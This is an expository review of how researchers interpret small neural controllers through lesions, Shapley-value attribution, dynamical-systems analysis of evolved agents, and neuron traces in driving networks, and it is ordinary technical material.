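In practice, researchers have to estimate mutual information by sorting values into bins and counting how often the binned values occur together. *Information Bottleneck in Control Tasks with Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks* (2017) used bins 0.01 wide to estimate how much information neurons in another pole-balancer carried about the pole's angle and angular velocity and the agent's position and velocity. With bins of that width, a neuron that alternated between 0.492 and 0.498 would appear to carry no information, even though the next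 layer could amplify the difference.

Mutual information also doesn't measure whether the rest of the network uses the information a neuron carries, so it would overrate the interneuron with no working outputs. The estimate is likely to work better in feed-forward networks, where a neuron's output depends only on the current observation. In the worm circuit, a neuron that stored an earlier angle could be essential for working out the pole's speed, yet carry less information about the current angle than a neuron that only copied the current angle.

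Results for image classifiers were more mixed. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, ranked neurons by several measures, including mutual information with the image's class, and removed more and more of them in that order. Class selectivity, a measure of how strongly a neuron favours particular classes, was a poor guide to performance across the whole network. The information measures were more useful within a single layer. Ranking neurons from different layers together is therefore less trustworthy than ranking those within one layer.

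The lesions also showed that the same hidden neurons could serve several of the three tasks, though the amount of sharing differed between networks that behaved alike. A lesion might damage only walking in one network but all three tasks in another. A map of which neurons do what in one trained network therefore can't be used to explain the others.

Neuron sharing between tasks is easier to interpret if the tasks are clearly different. An inverted pendulum and a cart-pole both involve balancing, so one neuron might serve both because they need similar responses. *Multifunctionality in embodied agents* (2018), which traces reuse in the dynamics of an evolved agent, checked whether its two tasks were similar in this way and found that agents evolved to balance a pole were no better than random ones at catching circles and avoiding lines.

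Silencing groups of neurons can reveal shared parts that silencing single neurons doesn't. The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills* describes a network that was trained on many tasks and had clusters of neurons that performed reusable operations, such as holding something in memory. Deleting a cluster affected only the tasks that relied on its operation.

Benson and colleagues judged the two predictors against the effects of lesioning individual neurons. That standard can also be wrong, because removing a single neuron may have little effect even when that neuron contributes a great deal. Researchers had encountered this problem about two decades earlier in evolved agents that searched for food.

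### Command neurons in foraging agents

In *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (2001) evolved simulated agents to collect food and avoid poison on a grid. The food lay in one corner and the poison was everywhere. An agent could tell them apart only when it stood on them. Each agent had a recurrent network of 15 to 50 neurons that were either on or off. An episode lasted 150 steps.

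Successful agents switched between exploring and grazing. When exploring, they moved in straight lines and ignored items to the side. When grazing, they turned to inspect nearby items and stayed within a small area. The researchers averaged each neuron's activity in each grid cell over thousands of episodes and found a neuron that was usually on outside the food zone and off inside it.

They then forced the neuron on or off. The agents explored when it was on and grazed when it was off, regardless of where they were. This experiment justifies calling it a command neuron, because the activity map alone would have been equally consistent with a neuron that registered the agent's location but had no effect on its behaviour.

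In one agent with a particularly simple network, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues also fixed each interneuron in turn at its average activity. Only fixing the command neuron significantly reduced the agent's score. The combined, varying activity of the other interneurons was still essential, although each one was dispensable while the others remained active. Eating switched the command neuron off, and the irregular input from the other interneurons eventually switched it back on, which gave the agent a short-term memory of its last meal.

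Not every agent had a command neuron. When the food zone was in the middle of the grid, some agents still switched between kinds of behaviour, but no single neuron was responsible for the switch.

### Neurons that can replace each other

In the simplest case of redundancy, performance is 100 if either of two neurons works and 0 if neither does. Lesioning either neuron alone leaves performance at 100, so the measured contribution of each is 0, even though lesioning both reduces performance to 0.

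The remedy is to lesion neurons in combination. Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, fitted one contribution value to each neuron so that the values together predicted the effects of many different lesions:

predicted performance = f(m₁c₁ + m₂c₂ + … + m_N c_N)

Here c is a neuron's contribution, and m is 1 if the neuron is intact and 0 if it is lesioned. The sizes of the contributions add up to 1. The function f can have any shape as long as it never falls when its input rises. The fitting procedure starts with random contributions and finds the f that best matches the measured performances. It then keeps f fixed and adjusts the contributions, and repeats both steps until the error stops shrinking.

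For the two redundant neurons, contributions of 0.5 each fit all four cases exactly. The total is 0 with neither neuron, 0.5 with either one and 1 with both, so f only has to equal 0 at 0 and 100 at both 0.5 and 1. If f had to be a straight line, no contributions could fit all four cases.

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues tested the procedure on a ten-neuron network they had designed to be hard to analyze. Correlating activity with performance assigned a high contribution to a neuron that had no effect, and lesioning one neuron at a time missed three redundant neurons. The fitted contributions were correct in both cases. Trained on 64 of the 1,024 possible lesion combinations, the procedure predicted performance for 230 test combinations with a correlation of 0.998 to the measured values.

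The method also worked on three evolved foraging controllers, with correlations between 0.992 and 0.9999. The command neuron had a high contribution in all three. The motor neurons had contributions near zero in the agent that could sense its position, but mattered in the two agents whose memory relied on feedback from them.

The contributions also provide a measure of how concentrated a task is in a few neurons:

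localization = (standard deviation of the contributions) / √((N − 1)/N²)

The denominator is the largest possible standard deviation, which occurs when one neuron makes the entire contribution. Four neurons with contributions of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have a localization of 0.6. The three foraging controllers scored 0.56, 0.35 and 0.47, so even in controllers with a command neuron, much of the contribution came from other neurons.

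*Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (2003) describes this approach under its later name, functional contribution analysis. In evolved agents, the method's predictions for multiple lesions were significantly better than predictions based on single lesions.

However, one value per neuron is not always enough. For example, a robot might work only if neurons A and B are both intact or neurons C and D are both intact. It works with A and B but not with A and C, so B's contribution must be larger than C's. But it also works with C and D and not with B and D, so C's contribution must be larger than B's. No set of individual contributions can satisfy both conditions. Ruppin reports that the more complex evolved controllers had this kind of problem, and that predicting their behavior accurately required separate contributions for groups of neurons.

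### Dividing performance fairly

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, instead used an approach based on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide the proceeds of joint work fairly among participants. For a network, one starts with every neuron lesioned, restores them one at a time, and records how much performance changes at each step. A neuron's Shapley value is the average change in performance when it is restored, taken over all possible orders of restoring the neurons.

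The two redundant neurons can be added in only two orders. In each, the first neuron raises performance from 0 to 100 and the second adds nothing. Each neuron comes first in one order, so each has a Shapley value of 50.

Under this definition, interchangeable neurons get equal values, and a neuron that never changes performance gets zero. The values add up to the intact network's performance minus the fully lesioned network's performance. Unlike fitted contributions, Shapley values exist for every network, including the four-neuron robot, where each neuron gets 25.

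But Shapley values alone don't show how the neurons work together. Two neurons get 50 each if either is enough, if both are necessary, or if each independently adds half of the performance. One can tell these cases apart with an interaction term, which Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, calculated for pairs of connections:

interaction = (value of the pair together) − (value of the first with the second lesioned) − (value of the second with the first lesioned)

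For a network of just two neurons, this gives:

| How the neurons work | Loss after each single lesion | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 | −100 |
| Each adds half | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | 100 and 100 | 50 and 50 | +100 |

Single lesions add up to too little in the first row and too much in the third.

The main drawback is the number of combinations to test, which doubles with each extra neuron. The worm circuit's eleven neurons have 2,048 combinations, few enough to test them all. At 20 pendulum episodes each, this would take 40,960 episodes, less than a tenth of the half million that the search used to train one circuit. The circuit's 28 synapses have about 268 million combinations, too many to test in full, and 100 neurons would have about 10³⁰. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley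 value* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2006) therefore presents versions of the method for large controllers.

### Lesions in a network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single lesions with Shapley values in a network of 19 neurons that played the arcade game *Space Invaders*. The researchers evolved the network's wiring and connection strengths. Its 12 inputs summarised two frames of the game, so that it could tell which way the shots were moving, and it chose among six actions. It was a weak player, averaging 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,650 for a human. But it was using its inputs, because its score fell to 175 when the researchers fed it noise instead of the game.

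They lesioned each neuron and each connection by itself, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. In the single-neuron lesions, two of the inputs came out as the most important. In the single-connection lesions, cutting the loop from neuron 0 back to itself did the most damage. Yet removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections, including the loop, did no harm.

The recorded activity explained this contradiction. Neuron 0 was the output for "no action", and one of the inputs, neuron −4, kept exciting it. The loop was inhibitory and prevented neuron 0 from becoming active enough to win against the other actions. Without the loop, the agent froze:

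| Connection from −4 to 0 | Loop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Plays |
| Intact | Cut | Freezes |
| Cut | Intact | Plays |
| Cut | Cut | Plays |

Cutting the second connection repairs the damage caused by cutting the first. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect and have seen it in cats and humans.

If playing counts as 100 and freezing as 0, the loop has a Shapley value of +50 and the connection from −4 has a value of −50. Restoring the connection first makes the agent freeze, and restoring the loop then makes it play again. In the reverse order, neither step changes its behavior. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the same signs in the real network, with a large positive value for the loop and a large negative one for the connection from −4. Single lesions gave that connection almost no importance.

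The value is an average over many damaged networks, so it can differ from the neuron's or connection's effect in the intact network. For example, the connection from −4 has a negative value but is harmful only when the loop is missing. In the intact network, the loop keeps neuron 0 in check, and the connection does no harm.

Fakhar and Hilgetag attributed neuron 0's top rank in the Shapley analysis of neurons to its loop, but the loop can't be the whole explanation. Removing neuron 0 removes both its loop and its inputs, so the analysis never tests neuron 0 when it is active without its loop. The high rank must also depend on what neuron 0 does when other neurons are missing, which the freezing mechanism does not explain.

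Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activity traces. Lesions that changed the correlations more tended to reduce the score more, so the traces seemed to confirm the single-lesion ranking. But these changes in correlation had no relation to the Shapley values. Agreement between lesions and traces can therefore mislead, because two methods that both disturb one element at a time can miss the same interactions.

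### What a lesion leaves unexplained

A lesion can put the controller into states it never enters when intact. If a lesion in the pendulum circuit lets the pole swing beyond the range that the angle neurons can represent, the remaining neurons receive unusual inputs, and the pole may fall as much because of how they respond to those inputs as because of the lost neuron. Feeding the lesioned circuit the observations recorded in a normal episode and comparing its pushes with the original ones keeps the circuit's inputs normal, but can't show whether the changed pushes would make the pole fall.

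Smaller lesions reduce the problem. Keinan and colleagues treated a lesion as a noisy channel between a neuron and the rest of the network, and varied the noise from strong to very weak. With less noise, the neurons' contributions predicted the effects of new lesions more accurately and approached stable values, which the researchers interpret as the neurons' importance in the intact controller. Very weak noise also revealed neurons with long-lasting effects on the network.

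Silencing a neuron can also understate its contribution if the rest of the network adjusts to the loss. *Recurrent neural circuits overcome partial inactivation by compensation and re-learning* examines this in networks trained to make perceptual decisions. Freezing the connection strengths rules out relearning but not compensation. For example, if silencing a neuron weakens the push on a cart balancing a pole, the pole leans further, the sensory neurons respond more strongly, and the push may recover.

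The apparent effect of a lesion also depends on how performance is measured. In the worm circuit's pendulum task, lesioning the neurons that carry the cart's position might lower the score only by the small bonus for staying near the centre, provided the cart did not reach the end of the track during the episode. Measuring the cart's drift as well as the score would reveal the change in behaviour.

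Even a clean lesion with a large effect shows only that a neuron matters, not what it computes. Researchers found the same limit when they disabled the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time. For example, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues evolved some of their foraging agents with a position sensor and others without one. Both kinds had a command neuron that was quiet in the food zone, and forcing it on or off had the same effects in both. But when the researchers moved the food, the neuron's activity map stayed where it was in agents with the sensor, and these agents grazed in the wrong place and scored close to zero. In agents without the sensor, the map moved with the food because the neuron was responding to recent meals.

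Replacing a neuron with a model of what it supposedly computes is a stricter test than silencing it. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues did this to the command neuron of an agent without the position sensor, while the rest of the network ran as usual. Their model switched the neuron off after every meal and then switched it back on at random, with one probability per step near a wall and another elsewhere. With the best probabilities, the agent scored 0.39, compared with 0.42 for the best evolved agent. The model therefore captured most of what the neuron did, and the researchers attribute the remaining difference to variations in the switching probability that the model leaves out.

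## Evolved controllers studied as dynamical systems

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues had to move the food to learn what their command neurons responded to, because a neuron's activity also depends on feedback from the environment. In *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, Randall Beer argues for analysing the whole system of brain, body and environment rather than the brain alone.

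Beer and his successors in artificial life evolve a small recurrent network for a simple task, then model the network, body and surroundings with one set of equations. They explain the behaviour by how all three change together, and activity traces are only one of the things they use to do this.

### A neuron with two resting states

Their usual controller is the continuous-time recurrent network, or CTRNN. Each neuron i has a state y, which changes as follows:

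τᵢ · dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σ wⱼᵢ · σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here τ is the fixed time constant, the weight w is the strength of the connection from neuron j, and I is the input from the sensors. A neuron's output, σ(y + θ), lies between 0 and 1, and the bias θ determines how high the state y must be before the output rises.

If a single neuron has no connections and a constant input of 2, its state y stops changing at 2, so 2 is a fixed point. It is also an attractor, because the state returns to 2 after a small disturbance. The state's movement toward 2 is a transient.

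With a self-connection of weight 8 and a bias of −4, the same neuron has three fixed points when it receives no input, at about 0.17, 4 and 7.83. The outer two are attractors. The middle one is unstable, since a state just below 4 falls to 0.17 and a state just above it rises to 7.83. If the input exceeds about 1.07, the lower attractor disappears and only the upper fixed point remains. Mathematicians call such a change in the number or type of fixed points a bifurcation.

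Suppose the neuron is at 0.17 when a sensor delivers an input of 2 and then switches off:

| Duration of the input | State when it ends | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 time constants | 2.6 | Falls back to 0.17 |
| 4 time constants | 6.5 | Rises to 7.83 |

Only the longer input leaves a lasting memory, so a trace that contained just short inputs would not show that the neuron can store anything. The equation does show this, because it covers every state the neuron could be in.

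Networks of two or more neurons can also have limit cycles, which are closed loops of states that the network repeats indefinitely.

### Beer's circle catcher

In 2003, Beer published a detailed analysis of an evolved agent that moves left or right beneath falling objects to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Zednik (2011) explains the analysis in *Nature of Dynamical Explanation*. The agent has seven sensory neurons, five interneurons and two motor neurons. The model has 16 equations, one for each of the 14 neurons, one for the agent's horizontal position and one for the object's height. The object falls at 3 units of distance per unit of time, and the agent can move sideways at up to 5.

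Before approaching a circle or avoiding a diamond, the agent moves from side to side under the object several times, which Beer calls active scanning. The scoring did not require this behavior, and it isn't obvious from the equations.

Beer separately analysed how the object's relative position affects the agent's motion and how the agent's motion changes that relative position. For the effect of position, he calculated the velocity the agent would eventually reach if the object stayed at one position relative to it. Repeating this for every position gives a map, the steady-state velocity field, which shows where the agent would end up moving towards the object and where it would end up moving away.

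In a real trial the object keeps falling and the agent keeps moving, so the network rarely has time to settle. Beer therefore drew the agent's actual paths on top of the map. When a path enters a region that favours the opposite direction, the agent reverses if it stays there long enough and otherwise overshoots. Active scanning is a particular series of these reversals and overshoots.

Some invented numbers show what decides between the two. An agent is moving away from the object at speed 2 when it enters a region whose steady velocity is 2 towards the object. If its velocity approaches that value with a time constant of 5, the agent takes about 3.5 time units to turn round and travels 3.1 units of distance in the meantime. In a wider region it reverses, and in a narrower one it overshoots. (A footnote in Zednik has a high time constant making the reversal quicker, but it makes it slower.)

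The map also predicts how changing the agent affects its behavior. Shrinking the map's central region made the agent avoid objects more often, whether or not that was correct, and enlarging it made the agent catch them more often.

Beer also examined the interneurons individually. For each of four, he drew a map showing how much it contributed to the steady velocity at each position. The four maps add up to roughly the whole map. He left out the fifth interneuron because it seemed to play no significant role. These maps explain only how the network responds to each position, so explaining the scanning also requires including the movement that changes the position.

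This way of explaining the agent makes it hard to single out a "circle neuron". Clark's *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action* quotes Beer's conclusion that the network by itself does not "know" circles from diamonds, and that the distinction arises only as the network, body and surroundings interact. De Pinedo and Noble's *Mind/body problems?* also notes that Beer's close examination found no circle or diamond detectors, and adds that someone with only the equations might never discover what the agent's behaviour was for. Beer had to know that the agent as a whole catches circles before he could start his analysis.

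Clark is less sure that the approach will carry over to more complicated agents. Beer found that the agent decides only shortly before it acts, but he counted something as a decision only once it was irreversible. People often decide and then change their minds, or know that they are making a mistake while they make it. An agent with a separate process for judgement might well have internal states that stand for "circle" and "diamond", even though Beer's agent did not need them.

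### What the traces of a similar agent showed

In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, Fitzpatrick used an earlier design of Beer's to evolve another circle catcher, and plotted the activity of all five interneurons. Each one's activity correlated with the object's shape. The biggest differences between circle and diamond trials came late and resulted from the agent's decision. By then the agent was near the circle or far from the diamond, so its sensors were receiving different signals.

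Behavioural experiments were more helpful. Fitzpatrick swapped the shape partway through the fall and found that the agent responded to the new shape only if the swap came early enough. The agent also distinguished the shapes by width. A circle was 30 units wide, while a diamond with 30-unit sides was 42.4 units wide from corner to corner. The agent avoided a circle enlarged to a width of 42.4 units and caught a diamond reduced to a width of 30.

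The next experiment made a small, sudden change to each interneuron's state at different moments of a diamond trial. When the diamond started on the agent's right, changing three of the five neurons had little effect at any time. Changing neurons 2 and 5 could make the agent catch the diamond, but only between roughly steps 50 and 100 of 300. When the diamond started on the left, their mirror images, neurons 4 and 1, played this role instead.

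A label such as "neuron 2 detects diamonds" would therefore be wrong for most of the trial, and for every trial with the object on the left. Silencing whole neurons could also mislead. Averaging the results over trials with objects on the left and right might make four of the five neurons look important, and would not show when they mattered.

This doesn't rule out detectors in general. In another agent that Fitzpatrick evolved, one neuron's activity was high for diamonds and low for circles. How well neuron-by-neuron labels suit a network can therefore vary even when the task and the evolutionary method are the same.

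### One network, two tasks

Retraining the worm circuit for a new task changed both its parameters and its surroundings, so either change could explain why AVD worked through AVA in one task and AVB in another. Madhavun Candadai and Eduardo Izquierdo removed this ambiguity in *Multifunctionality in embodied agents* (2018) by evolving one network to perform two tasks with the same parameters.

One task was to catch falling circles and avoid falling lines. The other was to balance a pole attached to the agent. In both tasks the agent used the same seven rays of vision and the same two motor neurons, and no signal told the network which task it was in. The researchers multiplied the two scores, so that an agent could not make up for failing one task by excelling at the other. Their best agent with two interneurons scored 95.8 percent on catching and 95.4 percent on balancing. They then looked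 for reuse at three levels:

| Level | How they examined it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Evolved the smallest network for each task alone | Each task needs two interneurons, so the agent uses both for both |
| The network's own dynamics | Held the sensory input fixed and let the network settle | One attractor for each input, with some attractors shared between tasks and others not |
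| Transients | Recorded the network during the behaviour | Nearly identical activity in one phase of catching circles and one phase of balancing |

A network can use the same neurons for two tasks but move toward different attractors in each. Two tasks can also share attractors but follow different paths past them, because the input usually changes before the network has settled.

The most surprising result is the shared transients, periods when the interneurons' inputs and outputs and the motor neurons' outputs were almost the same in the two tasks. Yet during these periods the agent was keeping a circle at the edge of its view, on ray 1, in one task and a pole near the middle in the other.

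This is possible because the seven sensory signals reach the two interneurons only as two weighted sums, and many different patterns on the rays give the same sums. The outcomes differed because the agent's earlier movements had brought the circle to the edge of its view in one task and the pole to the middle in the other, and the same activity then kept each object where it was.

Someone with only the interneurons' traces from this phase could not tell which task the agent was doing. Outside this phase, the same two neurons with the same weights produced different traces in the two tasks because the agent received different signals from its surroundings. A neuron's role in one task is therefore weak evidence about its role in another, even when the network is unchanged.

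Candadai and Izquierdo analysed only their best agent in this detail. Its shared transients prove that such reuse can happen, but not that it is common. (Benson and colleagues' lesions suggest that the amount of sharing varies a great deal between networks.)

### Telling a partner from its shadow

A population of evolved circuits can show which features of one circuit are essential. In *The Dynamics of Social Interaction among Evolved Model Agents*, Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo evolved networks of two to four neurons for perceptual crossing, a task psychologists first used with people. Two agents move around a ring 600 units in circumference and have to find each other and stay together. Each agent can meet three things: the other agent, a "shadow" that copies the other agent's movements at a distance, and an object that never moves. Each has a single sensor, which responds to anything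 very close and responds the same way to all three.

The obvious shortcut for an agent is to use the shadow or the fixed object as a landmark. Merritt and colleagues discouraged this by also testing each agent in worlds without the shadows and in worlds without the fixed objects. They ran evolution 100 times for each network size, and 34 of the 300 resulting circuits scored above 0.99. When they retested all 300 from 36,000 starting positions instead of 78, for twice as long and with finer time steps, only 26 passed.

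The finer steps mattered because circuits evolved with coarse steps had often failed when simulated more accurately. These circuits had adapted to errors in the simulator, so analysing their equations alone would not have explained their behaviour.

The researchers analysed one three-neuron circuit closely. They treated the sensor's value as fixed and worked out the network's behaviour at each value from 0 (nothing nearby) to 1 (contact). At 0, the network has one attractor, a fixed point that moves the agent in one direction. At 0.12, this fixed point becomes unstable and a limit cycle appears around it. The limit cycle disappears between 0.5 and 0.6, and at 1 the network has two attractors. In practice, it approaches only the one that turns the agent round.

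This agent keeps crossing back and forth over its partner, so its neurons' traces also oscillate. Merritt and colleagues found that the limit cycle plays no crucial part in this oscillation. The rhythm comes from the agent's interaction with its surroundings. Contact turns the agent round, which breaks the contact, and losing contact sends it forward until it makes contact again.

The sensor's formula helps explain why the limit cycle matters so little. The sensor's value lies between 0.12 and 0.58 only when the object is between about 0.96 and 1.25 units away. An agent moving at a speed of 0.4 crosses that band in about 0.7 time units, and every neuron's time constant is at least 1. Unless the agent turns around inside the band, it leaves before the network can complete a cycle.

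The other robust circuits support this conclusion. Some of them cross their partner perpetually, as this one does. Others cross a few times and then stay close without crossing, and Merritt and colleagues call these minimal crossers. The table gives the number of circuits with a limit cycle:

| Network size | Perpetual crossers | Minimal crossers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 neurons | None evolved | 2 of 3 |
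| 3 neurons | 2 of 3 | 2 of 7 |
| 4 neurons | 2 of 5 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 4 of 8 | 4 of 18 |

Four circuits cross perpetually without a limit cycle, so a limit cycle is not necessary for perpetual crossing. Limit cycles are more common among the circuits that cross perpetually, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.34), and 26 circuits are too few to rule out a connection.

The analysis was less useful for predicting behaviour with unfamiliar partners. During evolution, each agent had only met a copy of itself. When Merritt and colleagues paired different circuits, some pairs found each other every time and others did no better than chance. Neither the presence of a limit cycle nor the type of crossing predicted which pairs would succeed. The circuit they had analysed closely also kept crossing an unresponsive decoy that moved back and forth at a fixed rhythm, and did so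 for many rhythms. The agent seems to react to certain patterns of movement, whether or not they come from a responsive partner.

### When the partner is too fast or too slow

Severino, Winkler and Barwich used the same task in *The Effect of Timescale Dependence on Dyadic Interactions* (2025) to study how an interaction fails when the partners run at different speeds. They evolved 111 robust three-neuron circuits, then sped up or slowed down one partner's movements and neurons together. In the circuit they analysed and others that worked similarly, the interaction broke down, on average, when that partner ran about ten times faster or slower than normal.

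To find out why it then broke down, they plotted the network's recorded states over its attractors. In their example circuit, contact gives the network two attractors, one for each direction of movement. It takes several brief contacts for the network's state to rise into the region where it can respond differently to a partner and a fixed object. With a partner, the oscillation dies down and the agent drifts along beside the partner. With a fixed object, the swings get longer until the agent passes the object and loses contact. A shadow goes by too quickly for the state to reach that region.

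When two agents differ greatly in speed, each one's partner resembles either a fixed object or a shadow. The slow partner barely responds, so the fast agent's network follows almost the same path as it does with a fixed object. The fast partner is gone before the slow agent's network can react, so that network follows the path it takes with a shadow. The single-neuron example with short and long inputs works in the same way.

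Some of the failures at high speed may come from simulation error. Severino and colleagues changed a partner's speed by changing the size of its time steps, so the simulator also solved the fast partner's equations less accurately, and coarse steps had often misled evolution in the earlier study.

### What the extra work buys

A trace records what a controller did, while an analysis of the coupled system also covers what it would have done after a push, with a different object or beside a slower partner. The analysis can explain why a behaviour is stable by showing which disturbances the system recovers from. Beer's map is the best example, since altering its regions changed the agent's behaviour in the expected direction. The work on social agents has been better at explaining failures than at predicting them. Severino and colleagues measured the speed limits before they found the reason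 for them, and Merritt and colleagues could not tell from the isolated circuits which unfamiliar partners would interact successfully. Two coupled three-neuron agents form a six-neuron system, which may have attractors that neither network has alone.

Analysing a controller as a dynamical system takes considerable work. Fitzpatrick found it hard to analyse a network of five interneurons directly and turned to experiments instead, and Merritt and colleagues fully analysed only one of their 26 circuits. Zednik, who defends Beer's approach, leaves open how far it will scale. One difficulty is that the number of combinations of input values grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A map with 50 values for each of two inputs needs 2,500 combinations, but a map of the same detail for HalfCheetah's 17 inputs would need about 10²⁹.

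The worm circuit is small enough that one could map its settled responses in the pendulum task. For each pair of input values, one would hold the two inputs fixed, let the seven neurons with dynamics settle from several starting voltages, and record the push. Comparing this map with the pushes in a real episode would show how much of each push came from the current inputs and how much from the circuit's recent past, which would be a direct way to look for the missing information about the pole's speed.

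The comparison would still need a recording, because equations describe everything a network could do, including much that it never does. At full contact, the three-neuron circuit that Merritt and colleagues analysed has two attractors that look equally relevant on the diagram, but the traces showed that the agent uses only one. Beer likewise laid real paths over his velocity map, and Severino and colleagues did the same with recorded neural states.

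## How trace explanations fare as networks grow

The controllers that Beer and his successors analysed as dynamical systems had at most five interneurons, and the worm circuit has eleven neurons in all. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) used nineteen neurons to steer a car. They argued that the network was still small enough to interpret, unlike the much larger networks that engineers normally use for driving.

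### Nineteen neurons that steer a car

The driving network is a neural circuit policy with twelve interneurons, six command neurons and one motor neuron, whose output determines the steering. The network receives 32 inputs, and 253 synapses connect the inputs and neurons. The team trained it on many hours of human driving around Boston and then tested it on a real vehicle.

The figures in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* show every neuron's output and time constant during a drive. The time constant varies with the neuron's input, as it does in the worm circuit. In *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), IST Austria's press release for the work, Ramin Hasani, one of the designers, made the stronger claim that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". He said this is impossible with larger deep-learning models.

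Recording every cell does not establish that every cell has a role. When Wang and colleagues removed command neurons from another driving network of the same type, the car completed the route without neuron 7, whose activity they could not relate to any state variable. The claim that every cell has a role therefore needs a lesion or similar experiment for each cell, as well as a trace.

### The network in front of the traces

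The bigger difference is in the inputs to the nineteen neurons. In the worm circuit, PLM's voltage represents the pole's lean because Lechner and colleagues assigned it that measurement. In the driving network, the controller's inputs are 32 numbers that a convolutional network computes from a camera image. The convolutional network finds visual patterns by applying the same small filters across the whole image. It is trained together with the controller, and nobody chooses what the 32 numbers represent.

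Most of the learning takes place in this first part. IST Austria gives 75,000 trainable parameters for the whole system. In *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*, Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024) list 1,833 parameters for a similar nineteen-neuron controller with 444 synapses, which works out at exactly four per synapse and three per neuron. On the same count, the 2020 controller has about 1,070 parameters, or 1.4 percent of the total. (The later controller probably has more synapses because it has more inputs. Its fully connected version has 1,577 synapses, which is what nineteen neurons and 64 inputs would give.)

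Suppose an interneuron is active on every left-hand bend. It could be responding to the curve of the road, or to a guard rail that stands on most of the left-hand bends in the recordings. The nineteen traces would look the same in both cases. To tell which, one would have to erase the rail from the images and record again. One of the 32 numbers may also already be close to the correct steering angle. The controller would then do little except smooth the signal and pass it on, and a description of its neurons would leave out nearly everything that keeps the car on the road.

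Researchers examine the convolutional part with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to it. Farsang and colleagues made theirs by tracing patterns found in the deepest layer back, layer by layer, to the image. The maps highlighted the road itself in summer and the edges of the road in winter. This is reassuring, but such maps don't show what the 32 numbers represent. A network could use the edge of the road to measure the road's curvature, the car's distance from the edge, or both.

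### Do the neurons follow the road?

Farsang and colleagues also measured how readable the traces were. They drove trained networks through a simulator, plotted each neuron's activity along the car's path, and computed the correlation between that activity and the curvature of the road. They then averaged the absolute value of the correlation over all the neurons. They compared liquid networks, whose time constants vary, with CTRNNs, whose time constants are fixed, and tested each kind with both the sparse wiring of a neural circuit policy and full wiring.

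| Network | Neurons | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, sparse | 19 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Liquid, full | 19 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| CTRNN, sparse | 19 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| CTRNN, sparse | 64 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| CTRNN, full | 64 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The third and fourth rows are the best evidence here about growth, because they share a neuron type and wiring style. Going from 19 neurons to 64 lowered the correlation by about 0.1. Switching from sparse to full wiring at 64 neurons lowered it by nearly 0.2. Full wiring did not lower the correlation in the liquid networks, though, so sparse wiring can't be the only reason small driving networks have readable traces. The standard deviations are all around 0.3, so some neurons followed the road closely and others hardly did.

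I would be careful with this score for another reason.

The networks learned to predict the curvature of the road, so the motor neuron's output is an estimate of that curvature. The score therefore mostly measures how much the other neurons resemble the output. If all nineteen neurons were copies of the motor neuron, the score would be close to 1, but the traces would show nothing about how the network computed its output. A neuron that tracked how long the car had been in a bend could be more informative and still score badly.

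A higher score didn't mean better driving either. With strong noise added to the camera images, the sparse 64-neuron CTRNN left the road in 5 percent of summer runs, compared with 11 percent for the sparse liquid network and 20 percent for the 19-neuron CTRNN. In winter the liquid network did best, leaving the road in 1 percent of runs, compared with 3 percent for the sparse CTRNN and 8 percent for the 19-neuron CTRNN.

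### From single cells to distributions

With a few hundred cells, describing each one in words stops being practical. In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) tried a method that engineers use on electrical circuits. They took each cell out of a trained LSTM, kept only the weights on its own input and its own feedback, and fed it two test signals: a step, which jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through, and a sine wave. They then measured the response in five ways:

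| Measure | Test signal | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Settling time | Step | Whether the cell is fast or slow |
| Change in output | Step | The cell's strength, and whether it excites or inhibits |
| Amplitude | Sine wave | The cell's strength |
| Frequency | Sine wave | Whether the cell shifts the timing of its input |
| Correlation | Sine wave | Whether the cell moves with its input or against it |

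Every cell gets the same test, so cells from different networks can be compared. However, the frequency measure can't detect an ordinary delay, because delaying a sine wave doesn't change its frequency.

The networks had between 32 and 320 cells and learned four tasks: recognising handwritten digits one pixel at a time, forecasting share prices, forecasting carbon dioxide levels, and classifying protein structure. None of these is a control task, because the network's output never changes its next input. They therefore lack the feedback that makes a controller's traces so hard to separate.

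As the team added cells, the average amplitude of a cell's response fell roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of cells. The distribution of settling times stayed about the same in most of the tasks, so larger networks kept a similar mixture of fast and slow cells. The exception was the protein network, which had begun to memorise its training examples.

If a cell's effect on performance shrinks in the same way, the effects of lesions become harder to detect. Going from 32 cells to 320 would make each effect a tenth as large. The random error in an average score falls only with the square root of the number of episodes, so detecting the smaller effect would take about a hundred times as many episodes.

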